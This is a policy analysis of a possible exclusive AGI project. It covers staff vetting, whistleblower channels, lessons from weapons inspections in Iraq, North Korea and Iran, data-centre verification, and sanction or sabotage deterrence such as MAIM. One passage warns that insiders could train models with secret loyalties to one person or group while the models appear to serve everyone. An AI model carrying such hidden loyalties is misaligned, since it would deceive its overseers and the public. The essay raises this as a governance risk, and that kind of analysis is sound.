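American rules generally limit clearances to citizens. An agency can give a foreigner with special expertise limited access if there is a compelling reason and investigators can check the previous ten years of that person's life. Walsh and colleagues point out that dual and naturalised citizens are eligible, although close ties to a foreign country can count against them.

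Many of the best AI researchers in the United States come from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers appeared at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among those working at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Most of the Chinese researchers seem to stay. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still were in 2025. The first 11 hires Meta announced for its superintelligence laboratory that year were all immigrants, and seven came from China, according to *The New York Times*.

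These figures record where researchers were born or studied. Some have since become American citizens, and the companies don't publish how many. But about 60 per cent of computer science doctorates at American universities go to people on temporary visas, so a citizens-only rule would also exclude much of the next generation of researchers.

Excluding foreign-born researchers could directly help a rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lost his American clearance in 1950 because the FBI suspected he had been a Communist. The government watched him closely for five years, then let him leave for China, where he led the development of its missiles. An AI researcher who lost a clearance would take similar knowledge home and would also have a grievance.

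Loyal foreign-born staff might also fail polygraphs more often. The National Research Council found evidence that truthful people who belong to stigmatised groups, or who are already under suspicion, can show the same physical reactions as liars.

### What the proposals ask of staff

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) proposes that the multinational MAGIC project have security clearances, closed buildings, an isolated computer network and strict access rules, and that it hire researchers from around the world. Each member country would probably have to rely on the others to vet their own citizens, as the United States relied on Britain to vet Fuchs. The members could investigate everyone jointly, but China, for example, would be very unlikely to let American investigators question its scientists' families.

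Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the most demanding proposal for an American project in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Staff would work in secure rooms under constant monitoring, take regular integrity tests and have much less freedom to leave. Aschenbrenner thinks only the government could provide security good enough to stop a determined foreign state.

Nobody knows how many researchers would accept such conditions. Many could earn millions elsewhere as long as private companies remained legal. The Performance Accountability Council admits that the vetting has led many qualified candidates to give up on government work. Other researchers would object to the project itself. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

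A ban on rivals would make the project the only legal employer for frontier AI work, so researchers would find it harder to turn down a job there. More people would join, including some who would rather not. A reluctant researcher who can't leave for a competitor may be more likely to leak information.

### When screening removes the people who would object

There is a good case for screening staff, because a thief who copies the weights can give a dictator or a terrorist group the technology that the project exists to contain. Applicants also agree to the checks, unlike citizens whose messages a government collects. Most people accept that those who handle nuclear weapons need clearances, and the same reasoning applies to anyone who can copy a superintelligence.

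The staff may be the only people who can stop the project's leaders from misusing it. A president or director who wanted to use AGI to seize power would need some of them to help, or at least to keep quiet. Screening could keep out the people most likely to refuse or speak out. Those who distrust the government might not apply, and adjudicators looking for "allegiance" may not distinguish loyalty to the country from loyalty to whoever runs it.

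Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, after concluding that Germany would not build a bomb. The head of security had a file of accusations that he planned to spy for the Soviets, and Rotblat showed that much of it was false. He had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so they never heard the argument that had persuaded him, although many of them had also joined the project because they feared a German bomb.

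AI companies have tried to silence their staff too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote Plan A, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though refusing could have cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. A government project could threaten staff with prison instead, and could end a critic's career by withdrawing their clearance. Since 2014, federal law has forbidden agencies to withdraw a clearance in retaliation for lawful whistleblowing, but the employee has to persuade officials within the executive branch that retaliation was the reason.

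Hastings-Woodhouse would give staff a formal way to object, modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A three-person panel, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, would have to resolve each complaint. Objectors could appeal, and a representative could speak for those who wanted to stay anonymous. Congress would also need to change the law, which now protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger". That is hard to prove when experts disagree about how dangerous a model is. A better test would be whether the contractor reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

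Under this plan, even junior technical staff could order an immediate halt to a training run. They would have to justify the halt within about an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the project's board would make the final decision. A spy could abuse this power, but could cause only a short delay without convincing anyone else. That risk seems worth accepting so that the people closest to a model can stop it in an emergency.

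These channels work less well if the danger comes from the leaders who control them. Staff would then need to reach someone outside the project, such as a congressional committee with cleared members, a court or, as a last resort, the press. Secrecy laws make going to the press a crime, and an exclusive project would have no competitors with the expertise to judge whether a whistleblower was right.

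Vetting staff also can't show whom the AI would obey. Forethought warns that a single project could more easily give its models secret loyalties, by training them to serve one person or group while they appear to serve everyone. Senior staff who had already passed every check would be best placed to do this. Compartmentalization would help them, because few colleagues could see enough of the training to notice. The project could let independent reviewers examine all of the training, but each reviewer would then know enough to help a rival.

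## Inspecting states that do not consent

A government can search a suspected data centre on its own territory, but it has no right to enter one in another country. Foreign inspectors have gained access to weapons sites either because the winners of a war imposed inspection on the loser or because a state accepted it by joining a treaty. A state can later refuse inspectors it agreed to admit, as North Korea did in 1993 and Iran has done at its bombed nuclear sites since June 2025.

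| | Imposed after defeat | Accepted by treaty | Demanded of a state that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | Iraq from 1991 | Chemical Weapons Convention | North Korea in 1993, Iran since 2025 |
| Source of authority | UN Security Council | The state's own signature | A treaty whose terms the state disputes |
| Where inspectors may go | Anywhere, at any time | Anywhere, after notice and with secrets covered | Wherever the state lets them |
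| If the state blocks them | Sanctions and air strikes | Complaint to other members and the UN | Complaint to the UN |

The agreement Scher and colleagues propose relies on inspection that both the United States and China have accepted. A project that shut China out would have no such agreement with it.

### UNSCOM's powers in Iraq

In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and any missile with a range over 150 kilometres. Economic sanctions would continue until it did. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy the weapons, and gave the nuclear work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Iraq accepted the terms three days later.

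New Lines Magazine's *The Disarming of Iraq* recounts that before the Gulf War the IAEA inspected the nuclear material Iraq declared and found nothing wrong. Iraq had been trying to build a bomb with equipment it hadn't declared. The ceasefire therefore gave inspectors access to any place at any time. Their powers grew as Iraq resisted, according to the UN's chronology of the inspections. In July 1991 Iraq conceded the inspectors' right to stop and search moving vehicles. In October the Security Council approved permanent monitoring of Iraqi industry and told Iraq to accept any inspector UNSCOM chose.

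No AI inspectorate is likely to have such strong legal authority, and Iraq still obstructed it for seven years.

### Standoffs from 1991 to 1993

In June 1991, inspectors tried to intercept trucks carrying machines for enriching uranium, and Iraqi guards fired warning shots. In September another team found documents about the secret nuclear weapons programme. The inspectors refused to give up the papers, so Iraq kept the team in a car park for four days, until the Security Council threatened to act.

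In July 1992, Iraq kept UNSCOM inspectors out of its agriculture ministry for three weeks. When they got in, they found signs that someone had removed material in the meantime. In January 1993, Iraq banned UNSCOM's aircraft but backed down after American, British and French air raids.

UNSCOM could overcome a refusal as long as the Security Council backed it and Iraq believed the threats. But every delay gave Iraq time to hide evidence.

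### The weapons UNSCOM destroyed and the programme it nearly missed

UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent, according to the UN's list of its achievements. It had destroyed most of the chemical weapons by mid-1994.

The biological programme was much harder to find, because it was smaller and used ordinary laboratory equipment. Iraq denied for four years that it had one. The programme's main factory, Al Hakam, supposedly made animal feed. After visiting Al Hakam and three other sites in 1994, one team reported internally that Al Hakam could not produce biological weapons. Other UNSCOM staff were furious, according to a former official's account summarised by CBW Events.

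UNSCOM uncovered Iraq's biological weapons programme through trade records. Suppliers told the inspectors that they had sold Iraq about 40 tonnes of the material used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed, and Iraq couldn't explain where much of it had gone. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents, but denied putting them in weapons. The next month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents, and handed over a large collection of documents that it said Kamel had hidden on a chicken farm. Inspectors had the biological weapons plant at Al Hakam demolished in 1996.

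The inspectors forced the first admission before the defection, but they needed the defection to learn the rest. AI inspectors could do something similar with chip sales records. They could also repeat the 1994 team's mistake, since the buildings and machines for forbidden training look the same as those for permitted work.

### How the United States used the inspections for spying

UNSCOM had no intelligence service, so it relied on governments for experts, equipment and information. This help could be very useful. American intelligence, for example, led the inspectors to the nuclear documents in 1991. But the arrangement also let the United States use UNSCOM as cover for spying.

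UNSCOM's camera network eventually covered more than 300 Iraqi sites. In March 1996 the network began sending its pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999) reports that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives who hid antennas inside them. The antennas could pick up messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops, which had little to do with banned weapons. The CIA told UNSCOM's American deputy chairman about the operation, but neither of the two men who chaired the commission in those years.

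Gellman relied on documents and unnamed officials. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first chairman, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians often took the relays apart and should have found the antennas. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reported that the White House insisted everything the United States did was meant to help UNSCOM. But the Clinton administration had already confirmed a separate operation to intercept the coded radio messages of Iraq's security services, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. UNSCOM's leaders knew about that operation because it helped them find out what Iraq was hiding.

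American officials told Gellman that they had considered the danger of discrediting arms control and judged discovery unlikely. UNSCOM reported to the Security Council, but the Council could not hold some of the people working under UNSCOM's name to account because they answered to Washington.

Spying also gave Iraq a real reason to resist inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, note that the organisation that hid Iraq's weapons also protected Saddam. Inspectors who investigated how the weapons were hidden would learn how Saddam was guarded, at a time when the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing this risk. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof that Iraq still had weapons.

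### The collapse in 1998

In September 1997, inspectors waiting outside a site filmed Iraqis burning documents and dumping the ashes in a river. Iraq then declared eight presidential sites off limits, and in November it expelled UNSCOM's American staff. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, flew to Baghdad in February 1998 and negotiated a compromise that let diplomats accompany the inspectors into the presidential sites. The inspectors completed their first visits to all eight by early April.

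The compromise lasted only a few months. Russia and France wanted to end the sanctions, while the United States and Britain wanted the inspections to continue. The Iraqi leadership had little to gain by cooperating. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) explains in *Cheater's Dilemma* that both admitting more and denying everything made an end to sanctions unlikely. In August Iraq blocked new inspections, and at the end of October it stopped working with UNSCOM altogether. It gave way in November under threat of air strikes, but UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported in December that it was still obstructing the work. UNSCOM evacuated its staff on 16 December, just before American and British bombing began, and Iraq never let it return.

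### What inspectors and invaders found in 2003

A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC. The Washington Institute notes that France, Russia and China abstained from the vote. UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees, whereas many of UNSCOM's had been on loan from governments. Iraq kept UNMOVIC out until November 2002, when an American invasion seemed likely.

In less than four months UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections. It found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and began destroying them, but found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion of Iraq, the IAEA reported no sign that the country had revived its nuclear programme. It had also shown that documents about a uranium deal with Niger were forgeries, and that some aluminium tubes were for small rockets, not for enriching uranium as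 the CIA thought.

The Iraq Survey Group, a later American-led search, also found no stockpiles, although troops came across chemical shells from before 1991. Coe and Vaynman cite the group's finding that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but planned to restart them once sanctions ended.

The inspectors had therefore done much better than most people in Washington believed, and better than the intelligence agencies, but they couldn't prove it. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), Iraq had secretly kept about two thirds of its working missiles and all its biological weapons in 1991, and said it had destroyed them that summer without witnesses. Inspectors could not easily tell a weapon Iraq had secretly destroyed from one it was still hiding. The British Iraq Inquiry records that UNSCOM could never confirm the destruction of seven Iraqi-built missiles.

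A government that deleted a forbidden AI model would have even more trouble proving it than one that destroyed its missiles. Inspectors can count missile wreckage, but nobody can rule out a copy of the model somewhere else by examining a computer.

### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans these weapons for everyone, and nearly every state is a member. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit declared factories and stores. If a member suspects another of cheating, it can request a challenge inspection of any place in that country, declared or not, and the host has no right to refuse.

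| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW tells the host which site it will inspect |
| Arrival | Inspectors reach an agreed entry point, such as an airport |
| Within 12 hours of arrival | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 36 hours | The host takes the inspectors to the edge of the site |
| Within 108 hours | The host lets them in |
| Up to 84 hours of inspection | The inspectors do their work, unless the host agrees to more time |

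The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop a challenge inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. This takes a three-quarters majority, according to the nuclear security organisation NTI, so 31 of the council's 41 members must vote against the inspection, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. Otherwise, the inspection goes ahead. If an AI treaty instead required a majority to approve each inspection, the host's friends could protect it by not voting.

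The procedure also protects secrets through a system called managed access. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment with sheets and log off its computers. It may limit chemical tests to checking whether banned substances are present. In a large complex, it may let inspectors choose a sample of buildings at random instead of entering them all. It must make every reasonable effort to show in other ways that the parts it has covered or closed have nothing to do with chemical weapons.

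### Why nobody has requested one

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but didn't ask for an inspection. In April 2018, a Syrian government helicopter dropped chlorine on the town of Douma and killed about 43 people. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, examined whether a member should respond to the attack by requesting an inspection, and called such a request "uncharted territory".

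An accuser has several reasons to hold back:

- It has to explain its suspicion, which may reveal a spy or a method of surveillance.
- The host has up to five days between the warning and the inspectors' entry to clean up. If they then find nothing, the host can claim to be innocent and the accuser looks foolish or dishonest.
- The accused state may retaliate by requesting an inspection of one of the accuser's military bases.
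- Milder methods are available. Members can ask each other for explanations in private, and in Syria the OPCW used fact-finding missions, which didn't require any member to make a formal challenge.

Each year without a request also makes the first one seem more hostile. The Arms Control Association (2021) urged members to set a precedent.

The power may still deter some cheating, since a government building a secret factory can't be sure that nobody will ask to inspect it. But there is no way to measure this effect, and a power that everyone is afraid to use probably doesn't deter much. An AI treaty could reduce the fear by letting each member request a fixed number of inspections a year without justifying them. Requests would then be routine and wouldn't amount to accusations.

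Negotiators would still have to agree on the quota. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while the Soviet Union offered three. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political rather than technical judgments. The two countries also disagreed about how to inspect, and they settled for a treaty that still allowed underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from a distance.

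### North Korea's refusal in 1993

The IAEA can ask for a "special inspection" if a state's account doesn't explain what inspectors have found. It has used this power very rarely, and one of the few cases was in 1992, when Romania's new government invited inspectors to examine what the old regime had done.

North Korea let IAEA inspectors in for the first time that same year. It said it had separated plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, only once and in a tiny quantity, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. American satellite photographs also showed two places at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that looked like hidden waste stores, where further samples might reveal how much plutonium North Korea had.

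In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect both places. North Korea replied that they were military sites and accused the agency of acting on an enemy's intelligence. On 12 March it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze its plutonium production but put off the inspection for years. That deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006.

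The IAEA needed only a few samples to show that North Korea's declaration was false, but it had no power to make the country admit inspectors. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's exit clause also gave North Korea a lawful way to avoid further inspection. An AI treaty could require states to hand over or switch off their chips before leaving, but a government prepared to break its promises could break that commitment too.

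In 1997 the IAEA introduced an Additional Protocol that lets inspectors visit undeclared places, often with only 24 hours' notice. It applies only to states that choose to accept it.

### Iran since the 2025 strikes

Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement with the United States and other powers set a 24-day limit on disputes over suspicious sites. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to settle the matter themselves, a commission then had seven days to vote on it, and Iran had three more to comply. The Intercept (2015) defended Iran's refusal to accept inspections without notice, arguing that every country has legitimate military secrets and that the United States had used inspections in Iraq to collect such secrets. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021.

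In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, destroying or badly damaging its three known enrichment plants. Since then the IAEA has been unable to check what happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium that is close to weapons grade. The agency should normally verify such material every month. Its director general has said that Iran could use the stockpile to make as many as ten bombs.

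According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the IAEA does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran first declared in June 2025. Inspectors cancelled their visit to the plant because the bombing began on the day they were due to go.

In June 2026, during a second war, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the fighting, and the head of the IAEA expected inspections to resume (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). But Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*). In August its atomic energy chief demanded an agreed procedure for inspecting sites in wartime (PressTV, the Iranian state broadcaster, *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new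 protocol established*, 2026). By November Iran was refusing to discuss monitoring at all while the American president threatened further attacks.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to the inspectors' return (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The IAEA had inspected only one place in Iran that quarter, the undamaged nuclear power station at Bushehr. Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran for the disruption meant blaming the victim (PressTV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

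Iran may well be hiding something, and it has a legal duty to let the inspectors in, but its objection is also reasonable. Anyone who learned where the uranium is could help the next attack, and two of the governments that want the information have already bombed these sites. Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for details of its nuclear programme. Scher recommends similar rewards for exposing covert AI research, which would give a host government another reason to suspect every inspector.

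### What inspectors would need to see in a data centre

Arms-control specialists have begun to apply this history to AI. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley imagines an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare every training run above a set size. Data centres would keep records that nobody could alter without leaving traces. A jointly run office would compare the records with lists of chips, and could ask for managed access if something looked wrong.

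The inspectors would learn more at each step than whether the host was keeping its promise:

| Question | What inspectors need to see | What else they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Are all the chips declared? | Serial numbers, floor plans and locked rooms | How much computing power the host has, and where the building is vulnerable |
| Are they training a model? | Power use and network traffic | When the host is preparing a new model |
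| How large is the run? | Records of each chip's work | Who uses the site and for what |
| Is the research permitted? | Training code | Methods that a rival could copy |
| What can the model do? | The model itself | The weights, if someone copies them |

Counting chips is fairly safe for the host state, since satellites can already find a large data centre. Reading the code is far more dangerous because an inspector could leave with the weights or the training method, whereas a nuclear inspector can't carry away a plant's uranium. Many data centres also hold hospital, bank and government records that have nothing to do with the treaty.

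Managed access could protect some of this. The host could switch off screens and let inspectors open server racks chosen at random. If 20 of 1,000 racks held undeclared chips and the inspectors opened 100, they would have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. Instruments that check for only one thing would also help. When the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating their 1987 ban on medium-range missiles, American officials proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then realised that they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. The final treaty provided for a sensor at a factory exit that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. The clamp-on power meter for spotting training would serve much the same purpose.

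The chemical treaty's timetable would be far too slow for AI, because the host has at least a day after the warning before it must start recording vehicles leaving the site. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers that weigh about 260 kilograms together, so two people with a van could remove them in an hour. A hall with thousands of chips is harder to empty, but its operators could stop a forbidden run and delete the evidence in minutes. Inspectors would have to rely on meters and records that were in place before they suspected anything. They would use surprise visits mostly to check that nobody had tampered with the meters or hidden other chips on the site.

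None of this equipment is ready for a treaty. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), by Shih, Song and colleagues from China, the United States and elsewhere, describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, with methods that vary in maturity. *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), by Panda with James McKeon, warns that politics has been a bigger obstacle than technology in nuclear verification and probably will be for AI. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI safety. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists access and verification among the worries that could derail the talks.

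### When a rival sends the inspectors

Coe and Vaynman explain the failure of most arms control with a mathematical model. Suppose a covert project has a chance *p* of succeeding each year, and inspectors have a chance *d* of detecting it if it hasn't succeeded yet. Let *G* be what success would be worth to the cheating state, and *S* the most that an honest state could gain from the agreement, each compared with being caught and punished. If the project costs little and the state values next year as much as this one, it has no reason to cheat as long as

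[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *p* × *G*

The left side is what a cheat can expect to lose, because the agreement ends if the project succeeds or gets caught. If *p* is 10 per cent and *G* is five times *S*, inspectors need a 44 per cent chance of catching the project each year. If *G* is eight times *S*, they need a 78 per cent chance.

Better access raises *d*, but it also helps the inspecting state win a war or a race against its host. With enough access, the inspecting state would gain more by using what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. An agreement is possible only if inspectors can deter cheating with less access than that.

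An exclusive project increases the access inspectors need and reduces the access the inspected state can safely allow. Inspectors need more because the state gives up AGI while its rival builds it, so it gains less from the agreement (*S* is smaller) and has more to gain by cheating (*G* is larger). The state can safely allow less because the project could immediately use any stolen method. Under a common halt, a stolen method would be much less useful, since no member could lawfully use it in a large training run.

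A common limit also lets each side inspect the other. If Chinese inspectors in Texas behave badly, the United States can have its own inspectors make things difficult for their hosts in China, or it can shut the Chinese inspectors out, and both governments know it. An exclusive project would have to open its own data centres to get this protection. It could do so to show that it was following safety rules, but if Chinese inspectors learned how it trained its models, the monopoly would weaken.

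Daley reaches a similar conclusion about a rule that only requires countries to declare their training runs. Such a rule appeals to both sides if neither expects a small lead to become permanent. If the leader does expect that, it has no reason to warn its rival, and an exclusive project is an attempt to make a lead permanent.

The best counterexample is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most of the world accepts inspections that the nuclear powers can avoid. Panda distinguishes this system, which checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, from arms control, in which states check each other's compliance with agreed limits. Unequal inspection has lasted partly because most of the treaty's members never wanted a bomb or relied on an ally that had one. The inspectors also work for an international agency, although North Korea called the agency a tool of its enemy for relying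 on American photographs.

A neutral agency could inspect on an exclusive project's behalf and report only whether a state was obeying the ban. That would reduce the danger of theft, and some countries with no prospect of building AGI might accept it in return for access to the project's models. China has the chips and the ambition to compete, so even neutral inspection would require it to give up its own attempt to build AGI. The Security Council could not impose inspection on China as it did on Iraq, because China has a veto.

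## Sanctions, sabotage and military force against rival projects

A state that turns inspectors away can keep building AGI unless other states make it stop. They could cut off its trade, sabotage its data centres or bomb them. The published plans arrange these measures on an escalation ladder, so that enforcers try the milder ones first.

### From trade bans to air strikes

MIRI's draft agreement describes how enforcement would escalate in the most detail. A member that suspects another of cheating first asks for an explanation, which the accused must provide within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council can impose extra monitoring, take away chips, call for sanctions or recommend what Scher and colleagues call Protective Actions.

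Actions against a rival project include cyberattacks, seizure of its chips and military strikes on its hardware. Except in an emergency, members should first try trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They may not use an attack as a pretext for taking territory or overthrowing a government. They must also announce what they are targeting and what would make them stop.

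A member can attack alone, without the council's permission, on evidence it considers credible, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. The other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that follows the rules. It is hard to believe that China or the United States would keep that promise if the other bombed its data centres.

The rules also cover countries outside the agreement. A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. If it tries to build superintelligence after leaving, the remaining members may attack it.

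A MIRI essay argues that even one country that never joins the agreement could be a problem. AI researchers might move there, and its companies could undercut foreign competitors that have to pay for safety and monitoring. If members weren't sure they could stop a dangerous project, they might abandon the agreement and join the race. The coalition would therefore refuse to sell chips to non-members or buy AI services from them. Citizens of member countries would risk arrest for doing banned research anywhere in the world.

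The essay cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how to treat such countries, but neither is encouraging. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. The economist Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged that sanctions had at least partly succeeded in about a third of the cases they studied, and worked best when the demand was modest, which giving up AGI is not. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in an earlier edition of their work and accepted only five. A chip embargo can still slow a project without changing the government's mind, because the project's chips wear out and are hard to replace.

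MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a wartime alliance. Some governments and companies may want superintelligence so badly that no threat would deter them, and the members would have to defeat their projects instead. Britain and the Soviet Union fought Hitler together despite their hostility to each other, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. The comparison works well for a project in a third country, but less well if the United States or China cheats, because one of the two main allies would then be the enemy.

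### Mutual sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to sabotage each other's AI projects even without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It runs roughly as follows:

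1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces.
2. Its rivals couldn't trust a promise not to do so. They would also be in danger if it lost control of the superintelligence.
3. They would therefore disable the project before it succeeded. They would start with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and, if necessary, strikes on data centres.
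4. A state that expects this will not try to dominate the others, and will accept slower development that its rivals can see.

The main trigger for an attack would be an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most projections give rivals months or years to respond before a recursion produces superintelligence. They also think today's projects are easy to attack because frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have poor security, and a few suppliers make the hardware.

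*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that such a system is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose that governments discuss in advance what would provoke an attack, allow inspections and avoid making their own projects too hard to disable.

The theory differs from nuclear deterrence in an important way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a state that is considering a nuclear first strike. The strike disarms the enemy with probability π. Success is worth *V*, failure costs *D*, and the strike itself costs *I* either way. Striking is worthwhile only if

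*V* > [*I* + (1 − π)*D*] ÷ π

If *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, success must be worth more than about 120 when the strike has a 90 per cent chance of working, and more than 9,100 when it has a 10 per cent chance. Nuclear powers keep that chance low by hiding missiles in submarines, so their enemies can safely wait. In the paper's model of an AGI race, waiting is dangerous because the loser can't retaliate once the winner has AGI, and also suffers if the winner loses control of it.

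Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their theory doesn't depend on retaliation, because rivals would attack before the project was finished. This answers the paper's objection, but the theory then requires rivals to notice the project in time and stop it.

### Whether sabotage would stop anyone

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would find it harder to follow each other's progress than the theory of superintelligence deterrence assumes. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that AI development has nothing as unmistakable as a missile launch. A country could give its AI systems a little more of the research each month without ever taking a step that clearly justified an attack.

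Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would lead it to use nuclear weapons, and nobody has taken down its power grid. But a government knows whether it has ordered an attack on a power grid, while even the company doing the research may not know when that research has become fully automated.

Inspections would make the threshold clearer, but MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) finds the argument for them circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to get rivals to accept inspections by threatening sabotage, but a state can't make a precise threat until it knows from inspections what its rival is doing.

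Sabotage may also achieve only a short delay. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to the last good copy if someone corrupts the model. *Refining MAIM* notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. If an attacker disabled the same share of a project's chips, a 90-day training run would take 101 days. To delay the run by six months, the attacker would have to disable two thirds of the chips and prevent their replacement. In war games the essay describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other covertly, which slowed both without stopping either.

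A threat of sabotage might not deter a state from pursuing AGI, even if everyone believed it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that continuing would still be expensive, because the state would have to protect everything it built, and that its rivals could escalate to more damaging attacks. Those attacks would be risky for the rivals too. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

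Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives rough probabilities for each step of the theory, with China as the attacker. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, the paper gives a 60 per cent chance that it will mount attacks serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If it attacks, there is an estimated 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent. Each number is a guess, but the whole sequence can be unlikely even if every step is more likely than not.

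### An exclusive project as the target

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that any state seeking an AI monopoly must expect its rivals to disable the project before it is complete. If they are right, an exclusive project is more likely to suffer sabotage than to carry it out. A project that shut China out would threaten it with a rival's monopoly, the outcome they expect it to fight to prevent. The project would also concentrate several companies' best researchers and chips in one organisation, leaving China fewer targets to hit.

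The project could defend itself with better security, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this could make matters worse, because rivals who could no longer use sabotage or cyberattacks would have only missiles left to threaten it with. Delaney suggests that people who want mutual sabotage to work should build data centres in remote places and stop short of the strongest cybersecurity. An exclusive project can't follow that advice, because it needs the same defences to prevent theft of its model, and a theft would end its monopoly.

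China might choose not to attack. Karl Mueller, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), suggests it could let the Americans build AGI first, steal their methods and make better use of the technology. But he also stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thought a rival was about to become invincible could still start a war. He adds that a country that already had AGI might attack others to stay ahead, which is what the enforcers of an exclusive project would be doing.

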